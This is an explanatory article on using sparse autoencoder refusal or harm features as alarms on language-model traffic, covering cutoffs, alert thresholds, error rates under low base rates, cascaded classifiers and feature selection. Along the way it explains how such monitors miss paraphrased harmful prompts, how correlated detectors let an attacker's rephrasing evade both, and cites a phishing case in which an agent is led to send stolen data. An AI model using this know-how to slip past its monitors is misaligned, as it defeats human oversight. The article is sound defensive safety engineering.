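# Using sparse autoencoder features as safety alarms: what reliability an alert threshold needs

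## How an alert on an SAE feature works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Activations are the long list of numbers that a language model computes at each layer for every word or piece of a word. A single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. An SAE rewrites the list as a weighted sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary, and many of those entries do correspond to something recognisable. Each entry is called a feature (some papers write "latent"). Its weight in the sum, the feature activation, measures how strongly the feature is present, and a feature fires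 when this number is above zero.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported that Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet has features for cities and famous people, and also for insecure code, deception and the production of bioweapons. Features like these could be used as safety alarms. An operator picks a feature that tends to be active when the model declines a request (a refusal feature) or when a request is harmful, monitors its activation on live traffic, and raises an alert whenever the activation reaches a chosen level. Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading too much into the mere existence of such features, since a model can represent lying without telling a lie.

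Developers want alarms that read a model's internal state because the alternatives are unreliable or expensive. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), training a model to refuse harmful requests is not robust enough on its own, and using a second language model to read every conversation can double the running cost if it is as capable as the first. The model already computes activations when it processes a prompt, so a detector that uses them adds only a small calculation. Google runs detectors of this kind in its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes another, which screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, adding about 1% to total computation. Both companies use probes, a related kind of detector, rather than single SAE features. Anthropic also says that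 internal activations can signal harm before the model has formed a response, and that attackers find them harder to manipulate than the model's output. The second claim is open to doubt. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that, across 15 open models, monitors that did not simply copy the model's own decision caught no more reworded harmful prompts than its ordinary refusals did at the same false-alarm rate.

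### From prompt to encoder score

When a user sends a prompt to a chat service, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model processes the tokens layer by layer, and at each layer every token has its own activation vector $x$, an ordered list of numbers. The monitor uses the vectors from only one layer, because its developers trained the SAE on that layer. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for the Qwen family of open models, has a separate SAE for every layer. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each vector has 4,096 numbers and each SAE has 65,536 features. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features.

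The SAE has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, they are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ holds the weights of one feature. The encoder multiplies those weights by the corresponding numbers in $x$, sums the products and adds the feature's bias, a constant from $b_{enc}$, to get the feature's encoder score. The SAE cutoff, $\sigma$, sets weak or outranked scores to exactly zero, and its output is the feature activation. The decoder multiplies each active feature's activation by that feature's direction in the model's activation space and sums the results to produce $\hat{x}$, an approximate copy of the original vector. Training on ordinary, unlabeled text adjusts all the weights so that the copy is close while few features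 are active.

After training, the monitor doesn't need the decoder. It computes the encoder's score for one chosen feature and compares that score with the cutoff.

### The three common cutoffs

The earliest SAEs for language models used a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A ReLU by itself does not make features rare, so developers add a sparsity penalty to the training loss:

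$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|.$$

The first term measures the error of the copy. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total feature activation multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the developers choose. On Claude 3 Sonnet, this recipe left fewer than 300 features active on an average token, out of dictionaries of between 1 million and 34 million features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a toy model to illustrate a known defect in the recipe. When a feature is absent, its encoder score is usually low but not always negative, and a ReLU passes the small positive scores through as false firings. Lowering the bias would remove them, but it would also understate every true firing.

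Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest scores at each token and sets the rest to zero. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* work this way, with $k$ at 50 or 100. A feature can have the same score on two tokens and fire on only one of them, because more features scored higher on the other. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, distinguish this from a second case, in which a feature ranks among the top $k$ but the ReLU applied afterwards sets it to zero because its score is not positive. Because TopK ranks the features against each other, a monitor must compute the scores of all the features in the dictionary to determine whether the one it watches fires.

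JumpReLU, the method of *Jumping Ahead*, gives every feature a cutoff of its own, $\theta_i$:

$$f_i = z_i \text{ if } z_i > \theta_i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $z_i$ is the encoder score. A score above the cutoff passes through unchanged. Training learns the cutoffs along with the weights, under a penalty that charges $\lambda$ for each active feature regardless of how active it is. Raising a cutoff saves some of those charges and makes the copy of $x$ worse. The derivation in the paper implies that a cutoff settles where the two effects balance, that is, where dropping an activation right at the cutoff would add as much error, on average, as the price $\lambda$ that it saves. This matters for a safety alarm, because missed harmful prompts appear nowhere in that balance. A cutoff can be in the best place for copying activations and in a poor place for catching dangerous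 requests.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses JumpReLU as the cutoff in its SAEs, which are trained on every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind (2025) presents the versions for chat models as tools for studying jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and refusal, among other things.

Software can apply the wrong cutoff without any visible error. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) describes a case from Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama models. The SAE has a JumpReLU cutoff of 0.3555 and needs activations rescaled to a standard size, but a widely used loading library applied neither automatically. An operator who chose an alert threshold with one piece of software and ran the monitor with another could therefore be running a different detector. McDougall and colleagues avoid the rescaling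 error, though not the cutoff error, by folding the rescaling into the weights after training.

### Max-pooling and the alert threshold

The encoder runs at every token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 activations for the refusal feature, most of them zero. The monitor has to reduce these to one number. Max-pooling takes the highest, and the monitor raises an alert if that maximum is at or above the alert threshold $\tau$, a level that the operator chooses:

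$$\text{alert if } \max_t f_i(x_t) \geq \tau.$$

Taking the maximum activation across tokens helps detect a harmful sentence in a long, otherwise harmless document. If one token in 1,000 has an activation of 0.8 and the others have zero, the maximum is 0.8 while the mean is 0.0008. Kramár and colleagues use maxima in their detectors for this reason. The drawback is that a single harmless token above the threshold raises a false alert, and longer prompts have more tokens that could do so. Suppose, for illustration, that a feature wrongly exceeds the threshold on one harmless token in 100,000, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 10 tokens then has a 0.01% chance of a false alert, and one of 1,000 tokens has a chance of about 1%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who built Anthropic's probe, guard against such spikes by averaging scores over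 a sliding window of consecutive tokens during training.

One can also use only the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole prompt. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues compared this with max-pooling on prompts about bioweapons. Max-pooling gave better classifiers on their synthetic datasets, but the last token did better on their one human dataset. They were not sure why, and they described the work as preliminary. Live traffic comes largely from people, so an operator has some reason to test both methods rather than adopt max-pooling by default.

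A toy example shows how the steps fit together and where they can go wrong. Each activation vector has two numbers, and only one token in each prompt matters. The refusal feature has encoder weights (0.6, 0.8) and bias −1. The SAE uses JumpReLU with a cutoff of 0.5, and the operator has set the alert threshold at 0.3.

A harmful prompt produces the vector (1.0, 1.5). Its encoder score is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.8. This is above the SAE cutoff, so the feature activation is also 0.8. That is above the alert threshold of 0.3, so the monitor raises an alert. If someone rephrases the request and the vector moves slightly, to (0.9, 1.1), the score becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1.1 − 1 = 0.42. This is below the SAE cutoff, so the feature activation is zero and the monitor raises no alert, even though the score is above the alert threshold.

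The system therefore has two thresholds, and the operator sets only the alert threshold. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 or 0.01 would not make the monitor catch the paraphrase. Every alert threshold above zero and up to 0.5 produces the same alerts, because this feature's activation is always either zero or greater than 0.5. At a threshold of exactly zero, the monitor would raise an alert on every prompt.

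The outcome depends on the type of cutoff. With a plain ReLU, the refusal feature would have kept its activation of 0.42 on the paraphrase and raised an alert. With TopK and $k = 2$, it would be set to zero if the two strongest other features scored 0.9 and 0.5, because it would rank third, but it would survive if they scored 0.9 and 0.3. Huang and colleagues found that rare features in TopK SAEs often drop out when text is reworded.

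An operator who holds the SAE's weights could skip the cutoff and apply the alert threshold directly to the encoder score. Gao and colleagues use pre-cutoff scores to test whether an SAE has learned a known concept. But the scores below the cutoff include the weak false firings that the cutoff is meant to remove. Skipping it would catch the paraphrase in the toy case and would probably flag harmless prompts too, though only testing would show how many.

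### Counting the errors

A monitor can miss a harmful prompt or raise an alert on a harmless one, and a single figure for "accuracy" hides which it does. Take an invented chat service that receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, 100 of them harmful, with staff who can review 500 alerts a day. The base rate, the share of all traffic that is truly harmful, is 0.01%. Suppose that the refusal-feature alarm produces these counts in one day (all the figures are illustrative):

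| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 940 | 998,960 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that raise an alert, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that raise an alert, here 940 out of 999,900, or about 0.094%. Precision is the share of alerts raised by harmful prompts, here 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. If harmful prompts became more common but the mix of prompts within each row of the table stayed the same, recall and the false-positive rate would not change, because each uses only one row. Precision would rise a great deal, because it uses both rows.

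An alert threshold's recall and false-positive rate together make up its operating point, which here is 60% and 0.094%. Raising the threshold lowers each rate or leaves it unchanged. The service's staff can read only half of the 1,000 alerts, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but any increase risks missing some of the 60 harmful prompts that the alarm now catches.

Research papers often report a different measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold). It equals the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't describe performance at any particular threshold, so an alarm can have a high AUROC and still be unusable. Suppose 1% of the harmless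 prompts score above every harmful prompt, and the other 99% score below every harmful prompt. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch even one harmful prompt also raises alerts on that top 1%, which is 9,999 false alerts a day at the invented service.

The example is extreme, but milder forms of it occur. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) presents evidence from activation-based detectors that separate broad sets of harmful and harmless requests well. On pairs of requests about the same material, one harmful and one legitimate, the harmful request could score higher than its partner, but the scores of different pairs overlapped. No single threshold works well in that situation, because lowering it to catch more harmful requests also blocks more legitimate ones.

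The SAE cutoff limits recall in a way that other detectors do not. A harmful prompt on which the feature never fires has a maximum activation of zero, the same as most harmless prompts, so an alert threshold above zero cannot flag it. If the feature fires on 85 of the service's 100 harmful prompts, recall cannot exceed 85%, however many false alerts the staff are willing to read.

### How a linear probe differs

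A linear probe, the usual alternative, looks nearly identical on paper. It takes the same activation vector, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a bias, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b).$$

Apart from the bias, one row of the SAE encoder does the same thing, but its weights are learned differently. To train a probe, developers choose a concept to detect, then collect examples and label each one as harmful or harmless. Kramár and colleagues do this with prompts about cyberattacks, and Cunningham and colleagues with whole exchanges between a user and an assistant. Training then adjusts the weights toward the chosen concept by correcting the probe's mistakes on the labelled examples, until its scores match the labels as closely as possible.

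An SAE learns its features without labels, and people work out afterwards what each feature responds to. They may read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, have another language model summarise those texts, or compare the feature's average activation on examples with and without some property. A name such as "refusal feature" is therefore a hypothesis about what a direction represents, and the SAE learned that direction because it helps reconstruct activations. The feature may be narrower or broader than the operator's idea of harm, or only partly overlap with it.

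A feature's name tends to be based on its strongest activations, where the name fits best. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well texts matched a feature's proposed meaning, and the match was close at high activations and weaker at low ones. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. An operator who lowers the alert threshold to catch more harmful prompts therefore includes activations that the name describes less well. An alarm also depends on the feature firing reliably on text that does match its description, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to quantify.

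Training on labelled data can also teach a classifier the wrong cue. When Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts about bioweapons, the classifiers learned to treat instructions about academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness, because the two went together in the training data. The researchers then added each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, and classifiers on both raw activations and SAE features labelled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. The researchers found the fault through the SAE features, since a person can look up the texts on which a feature fires and see academic formatting there. A probe's weights over thousands of raw activations can't be interpreted this way. This interpretability is the main appeal of an alarm on a single feature, where each alert points to one feature at one token. It may not improve detection,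 however, and Bricken, Marcus and colleagues called raw activations a strong baseline.

A linear probe also has no SAE cutoff, so its score changes smoothly with the activation vector and the alert threshold is the only threshold in the system. A probe with the toy feature's weights and bias would give the two phrasings the same totals as before, 0.8 and 0.42. With an alert threshold of 0.3 on that total, it would raise an alert on both.

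## Deciding what the alert triggers and what error rates that requires

What an alert triggers determines how many errors the operator can tolerate. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, surveyed monitors for machines such as self-driving cars and found that most studies don't specify what should happen after the monitor raises a flag. They recommend starting from a safety objective, such as "the robot must not collide with a human", and using it to work out what the monitor has to detect. In one of their examples, a car that brakes for every object its laser senses would rarely hit a pedestrian but would hardly be usable. If it could tell pedestrians from vehicles, it could stop for pedestrians and only slow down for vehicles.

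A chat service can respond to an alert in four main ways. It can log the prompt for later study, send it to a second classifier, send it to a person, or block it.

### What each response costs

When the service only logs the prompt, a false alert uses some storage and perhaps reduces a user's privacy. A miss is worse, because nobody can later study a prompt that the monitor didn't store, so the operator can set the alert threshold low. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) similarly advises chemical plants not to raise alarms for events that don't deserve an operator's attention. It says a log may suit some of these events better, though someone may then need a system for assessing the entries. Logging doesn't prevent harm by itself, and if the log holds only the prompts on which the feature fired, the operator can't use it to learn about the harmful prompts the feature missed.

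Misses are also worse than false alerts when the alert goes to a second classifier, because a false alert only makes that classifier run once, while a missed prompt never reaches it. In an early version of their two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks they had on file, and accepted that about 10% of all traffic went on to the second stage. They also describe a system at OpenAI whose first tier checks only whether the content relates to biology. That check is far too broad to decide what to block, but it can work well for screening.

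Sending alerts to a person takes much more work. A false alert takes up a reviewer's time and, once the team is at capacity, displaces a true alert. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, argue that review capacity, rather than a target for precision, determines the acceptable false-positive rate in practice. They therefore look for the highest recall with a false-positive rate of at most 10%, and they cite earlier work on monitoring untrusted AI agents that allowed for human review of 2% of cases. For a service with a million prompts a day, those limits would allow about 100,000 false alerts and 20,000 reviews.

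Human review is also slow. A reviewer who reads an alert an hour later can suspend the account but can't recall data that an AI agent has already sent. In one transcript that Pramod and colleagues analyse, a user spreads a phishing attack over a series of innocent-looking requests to an agent. At message 25 the agent commits to sending the phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker, so an alert at message 71 comes too late. In attacks where the malicious instruction arrives inside a tool's output, the median window for stopping the agent is two messages.

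Blocking is fast enough, but every false alert then blocks an innocent user. *Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that surveys how AI companies screen their traffic, reports that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million prompts. Cunningham and colleagues write that the refusal rate and the amount of computation limited the system's viability.

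Whether a miss or a false block costs more depends on the harm each does and on how many of each there are. With $C_m$ as the cost of one missed harmful prompt and $C_f$ as the cost of blocking one harmless prompt, the operator wants to minimise

$$C_m \times \text{misses} + C_f \times \text{false blocks}.$$

Suppose 100 prompts in a million are harmful, and lowering the threshold would raise both recall and the false-positive rate by one percentage point. The change would catch one more harmful prompt and block 9,999 more harmless ones, so it would be worth making only if a miss is at least about 10,000 times as bad as a false block. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by giving the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate, because attacks are rare. These weights apply to rates rather than numbers of prompts, so with 100 harmful prompts in a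 million, one miss would count as much as about 1,000 false alerts, even though the false-positive rate has the larger weight.

An operator who blocks should also specify whether error rates are per prompt or per conversation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk as the chance that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. If the false-positive rate is 0.04% per prompt and errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 20 prompts has about a 0.8% chance of at least one false block.

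### Base rates and the review budget

At the invented chat service, 100 of the 1,000,000 daily prompts are harmful and the staff can review 500 alerts a day. Suppose its refusal-feature alarm has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The alarm then flags 90 of the harmful prompts and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The staff therefore face 10,089 alerts a day, and only about 0.9% of them come from harmful prompts.

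If the staff reviewed 500 of these alerts at random, they would find four or five harmful prompts. The alarm has a recall of 90%, but the service would act on less than 5% of the harmful prompts. Reviewing the 500 alerts with the highest activations would probably be better, but that is the same as raising the alert threshold.

Precision depends on the base rate $\pi$, the recall $R$ and the false-positive rate $F$:

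$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The numerator is the share of all traffic that raises a true alert, and the denominator adds the share that raises a false one. Solving for $F$ gives the highest false-positive rate that still achieves a chosen precision $P$:

$$F = \frac{\pi R\,(1-P)}{(1-\pi)\,P}.$$

With 90 true alerts a day, the service can raise at most 410 false alerts if it must stay within 500 alerts in total, and at most 90 if at least half of all alerts must be real.

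| Requirement at 90% recall | False alerts a day | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the alarm as it stands) | 9,999 | 1% | 0.9% |
| At most 500 alerts a day | 410 | 0.041% | 18% |
| Half of all alerts real | 90 | 0.009% | 50% |

The false-positive rate therefore has to fall by a factor of about 24 for the staff to handle the alerts, and by a factor of about 111 for half of the alerts to be real. A lower recall makes the precision target harder to meet. At 60% recall there are only 60 true alerts, so a precision of 50% requires a false-positive rate of 0.006%. In general, half of the alerts are real when recall divided by the false-positive rate equals the number of harmless prompts for each harmful one, which is 9,999 here. The current alarm has a ratio of 90.

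If one prompt in 100 is harmful instead, the service receives 10,000 harmful prompts a day, and the same alarm produces 9,000 true alerts and 9,900 false ones, a precision of about 48%. A false-positive rate of 0.91% would raise precision to 50%. But the staff could not keep up even if there were no false alerts, because the true alerts alone are 18 times their capacity. At that base rate, the service would need more reviewers or an automatic response.

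Published figures are often calculated at base rates closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000, or even higher. *StepShield* (2026) tests detectors of rogue behaviour in AI agents. Its best detector, a language model acting as a judge, had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. About 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, a base rate *StepShield* describes as realistic, so 60% of the detector's alerts were true. On the invented service's traffic, the same error rates would produce about 56,000 false alerts a day and 95 true ones, a precision of 0.17%.

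*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring, warns against this base-rate fallacy, in which a detector with good nominal performance produces mostly false alarms because the event is rare. It requires a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, assuming a base rate of 8%. No model it tested met both conditions. At 75% recall, those conditions allow a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. At the invented service's base rate, they would allow about 0.003%, roughly 870 times stricter.

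An operator therefore can't rely on the precision measured on a benchmark and has to estimate the base rate in the service's own traffic. Pramod and colleagues reject the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, for the same reason. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better if the test prompts resemble the real ones, but demonstrating a false-positive rate as low as 0.04% takes many thousands of harmless prompts.

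Some monitors can't reach a low false-positive rate at any useful threshold. One that Pramod and colleagues built gave its maximum score to about a quarter of the harmless transcripts, so any threshold that flagged anything also flagged that quarter. An SAE feature has no fixed maximum activation, so this exact fault is unlikely, but a similar problem arises if harmless prompts are among those that activate the feature most strongly.

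### Putting a cheap alarm before a stronger classifier

A false-positive rate of 0.04% is hard to achieve with one feature, so it makes sense to use the feature as a screen and a stronger classifier to select which prompts reach the staff. Anthropic's two-stage system uses a probe as the screen. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a version of it on a month of live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of prompts and the full system flagged 0.05%, or about 55,000 escalations and 500 final flags per million prompts.

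Suppose the invented service lowers its alert threshold until the feature alarm has a 5% false-positive rate, and the alarm's recall is still only 90%. The second classifier flags 95% of the harmful prompts it receives and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the feature alarm | 90 | 49,995 |
| Also flagged by the second classifier | 85.5 | 250 |

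The staff now receive about 335 alerts a day, within their budget, and about a quarter are real. The overall false-positive rate is 5% × 0.5% = 0.025%. The overall recall is 90% × 95% = 85.5%, lower than that of either stage. Even a perfect second classifier would leave overall recall at 90%, because it never receives the ten harmful prompts that the feature alarm missed.

The only remedy is to make the screen more sensitive. If a lower threshold gave the feature alarm 98% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, overall recall would rise to about 93%. But the second classifier would have to process twice as many prompts, and staff would receive 593 alerts a day, so the second classifier would have to be stricter too. Lowering the threshold may not work with an SAE feature, because no alert threshold recovers prompts on which the SAE cutoff has set the feature's activation to zero.

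Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade with two thresholds on the same probe. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only the cases in between to the larger model. This saves computation, but the larger model cannot correct the probe's misses below the lower threshold or its false positives above the upper one.

The multiplication in the table is valid only if the operator measured the second classifier's rates on prompts that the feature alarm had already flagged. Harmless prompts that set off a refusal feature might include chemistry homework, crime fiction and questions from security professionals, which are also likely to confuse another classifier. If the second classifier's false-positive rate is 0.5% on ordinary traffic but 5% on these prompts, the staff would receive about 2,500 false alerts a day instead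 of the 250 calculated from the ordinary rate.

Multiplying miss rates involves a similar assumption. It applies to a different arrangement, in which two detectors both read all the traffic and the service acts if either one fires. A harmful prompt then escapes only if both miss it. If each misses 10% and their failures are independent, 1% escape, or one prompt a day at the invented service. If the same ten prompts fool both detectors, all ten escape. Between these cases, with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the two kinds of miss,

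$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent failures.

Detectors for language models are likely to miss some of the same attacks, because developers may train them on the same examples and an attacker who knows about both will look for a phrasing that evades both. A refusal feature may well also be inactive on exactly those harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that reading activations helps. On jailbreak attempts, the scores of their probe and a separate language-model classifier were less correlated than the scores of two language-model classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. However, lower correlation does not establish independence, and they measured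 the ranking of scores rather than how often both detectors missed the same attack. It is therefore safer to run both detectors on the same harmful prompts and count how many both miss.

### What "safety-critical" means in engineering

Engineers call a system "safety-critical" if its failure can have catastrophic consequences, and they set numerical reliability requirements for such systems. The international standard IEC 61508 covers the electrical and electronic parts, including software. Designers estimate the risk without protection, decide what risk is tolerable, and require the protective function to reduce the risk to that level. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) gives the example of an accident that would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. A protective function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lowers the rate to about one death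 every 800 years.

To achieve that, the function may fail at most one in every 80 times the plant needs it. Engineers call this the probability of failure on demand, which Abrahamsen (2010) interprets as the average fraction of demands on which the system would not work. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* gives the formula as the tolerable hazard rate divided by the demand rate. If the invented service could tolerate missing one of 700 harmful prompts a week, its alarm would need a failure probability of 0.14%, or a recall of 99.86%.

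The standard groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The failure probabilities below come from a chart by the instrument maker PR electronics and match IEC's risk-reduction factors. The last two columns are not part of the standard; they convert the probabilities into terms that fit the invented service.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Equivalent recall | Missed harmful prompts, at 100 a day |
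|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 90% to 99% | 1 to 10 a day |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 99% to 99.9% | One every 1 to 10 days |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 99.9% to 99.99% | One every 10 to 100 days |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 99.99% to 99.999% | One every 100 to 1,000 days |

The upper limit of each band is exclusive, so an alarm with exactly 90% recall falls just short of the lowest level.

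The bands are a useful comparison, but they do not bind language models, and they fit this case poorly in several respects. They apply to functions that a plant needs at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, whereas the hypothetical alarm gets 100 demands a day. For frequent demands, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour, and even SIL 1 allows fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Ten misses a day would be about 40,000 times that limit. That comparison is probably too harsh, because the model may refuse a harmful prompt that the alarm missed, and not every harmful answer leads to an injury.

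A low failure probability also means something different for a detector with a blind spot than for hardware that wears out at random. If a feature doesn't activate on a certain phrasing, it will fail every time, and an attacker who discovers the phrasing can use it repeatedly. Average recall is then a poor measure of the service's safety. IEC uses the term "systematic" for failures that come from specification, design, software or later changes, and says the integrity levels exist because of them. It cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which 44% had their primary cause in the specification and 20% in changes after the system entered service. Calculations of failure probability also have to allow for shared causes of failure and imperfect tests. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) works through both effects for an industrial example.

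The bands also limit only failures to act. An alarm that fired on every prompt would never fail on demand but would be useless. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want evaluations to cover both the safety a monitor adds and the availability it takes away.

When a person has to respond to an alert, that person is part of the safety system. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action on one demand in 10, and that exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training can improve this to one in 100 at best. No such figure exists for people who review chat prompts, but if they also failed one time in 10, the two-stage system's 85.5 true alerts would lead to about 77 correct actions. Even with a perfect detector, these reviewers would take the correct action only 90% of the time, which is just outside SIL 1.

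A limited search, which did not systematically cover standards, safety cases or developers' system cards, found no document from 2025 or 2026 that sets a required recall for an activation monitor. The nearest figure is a limit on false alerts. To compare their probe with other classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that setting, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the version that reads every layer of the model, in a set of about 7,000 exchanges by people Anthropic had asked to attack its safeguards. An attack can also fail because the model gives a harmless answer, so this doesn't imply a recall of 98.6%. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. At the invented service, a 0.1% rate would mean about 1,000 alerts a day, twice as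 many as the staff can read.

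## Choosing a refusal feature and checking what it detects

The error rates above are for a refusal feature that has already been chosen. An operator starts with a dictionary of tens of thousands of unnamed features and has to find one worth monitoring. Researchers have mainly done this by collecting the features that are active while a model refuses a request, ranking features by how differently they respond to harmful and harmless prompts, or searching the features' automatically generated labels.

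### Starting from a known refusal

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) worked with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and a TopK SAE with 24,576 features. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and it refused. Fewer than 100 features fired on at least two tokens of the refusal, and they took these as candidates. To find out which of them affect refusal, they fixed a candidate's activation at a high value and counted the refusals on 250 questions from WildGuard, a test set of safe and unsafe prompts. Several features increased refusals, and they chose number 22373 because its effect was the strongest and most consistent.

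The list alone would have been a poor guide because it also contained feature 216, which makes the model discuss Western philosophy when amplified. Features for grammar, tone or punctuation can also fire on refusals, as they can on any other English text.

Amplification rules out many irrelevant features, but it shows how the model behaves when someone forces a feature on, and an alarm depends on the feature activating by itself. It also doesn't distinguish a feature that detects harm from one that causes refusal. With feature 22373 fixed at 12, the model refused 96% of WildGuard's unsafe prompts, up from 58%, but it also refused 68% of the safe ones, up from 6%.

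The candidate features also come from the tokens of the model's reply, and a feature that fires on an apology may never fire on the user's prompt. A monitor that reads only prompts would then not detect it, and one that reads replies would raise its alert after the model had begun to decline.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the method on two Qwen3 models. They started from one refusal to help hack a computer system, kept the features that fired on at least five tokens, and picked the most effective. This gave them feature 10661 at layer 18 of the 1.7-billion-parameter model and feature 6848 at layer 19 of the 4-billion-parameter model. Amplifying the second feature raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 69% to 95% on XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, but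 only from 41% to 55% on WildGuard. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that their features capture refusal behaviour that transfers unevenly, which is a risk when the search starts from a single example about hacking. Their count of refusals was also rough, because it included any reply that contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", so a helpful answer with a disclaimer could count as a refusal.

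### Ranking features by contrast

A contrast uses many prompts instead of one. The operator runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model and computes, for each feature $i$,

$$d_i = \bar{m}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{m}_i^{\,\text{harmless}},$$

where $\bar{m}_i$ is the feature's highest activation in a prompt, averaged over the set. The features with the largest differences become the candidates. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this ranking as a baseline for their own method.

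Ranking features by mean activation can favour one that fires strongly but rarely. Suppose feature A activates at 10 on ten of 100 harmful prompts and at zero on the rest, while feature B activates at 0.8 on 90 of them, and neither fires on harmless prompts. A ranks higher, with a mean of 1.0 to B's 0.72, but as an alarm its recall could never exceed 10%.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares firing rates, the share of prompts in each set on which a feature fires, which would rank B first. But subtracting one rate from the other gives harmful and harmless prompts equal weight, and harmless prompts are 9,999 times as common at the invented chat service. Suppose feature C fires on 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, and feature D on 80% and 0.01%. C has the larger difference, but with an alert threshold just above zero it would raise about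 50,000 false alerts a day, while D would raise about 100. Counting real alerts too, D's total of 180 would fit within the staff's budget of 500, and 44% would be real. C would be usable only as a screen in front of a stronger classifier.

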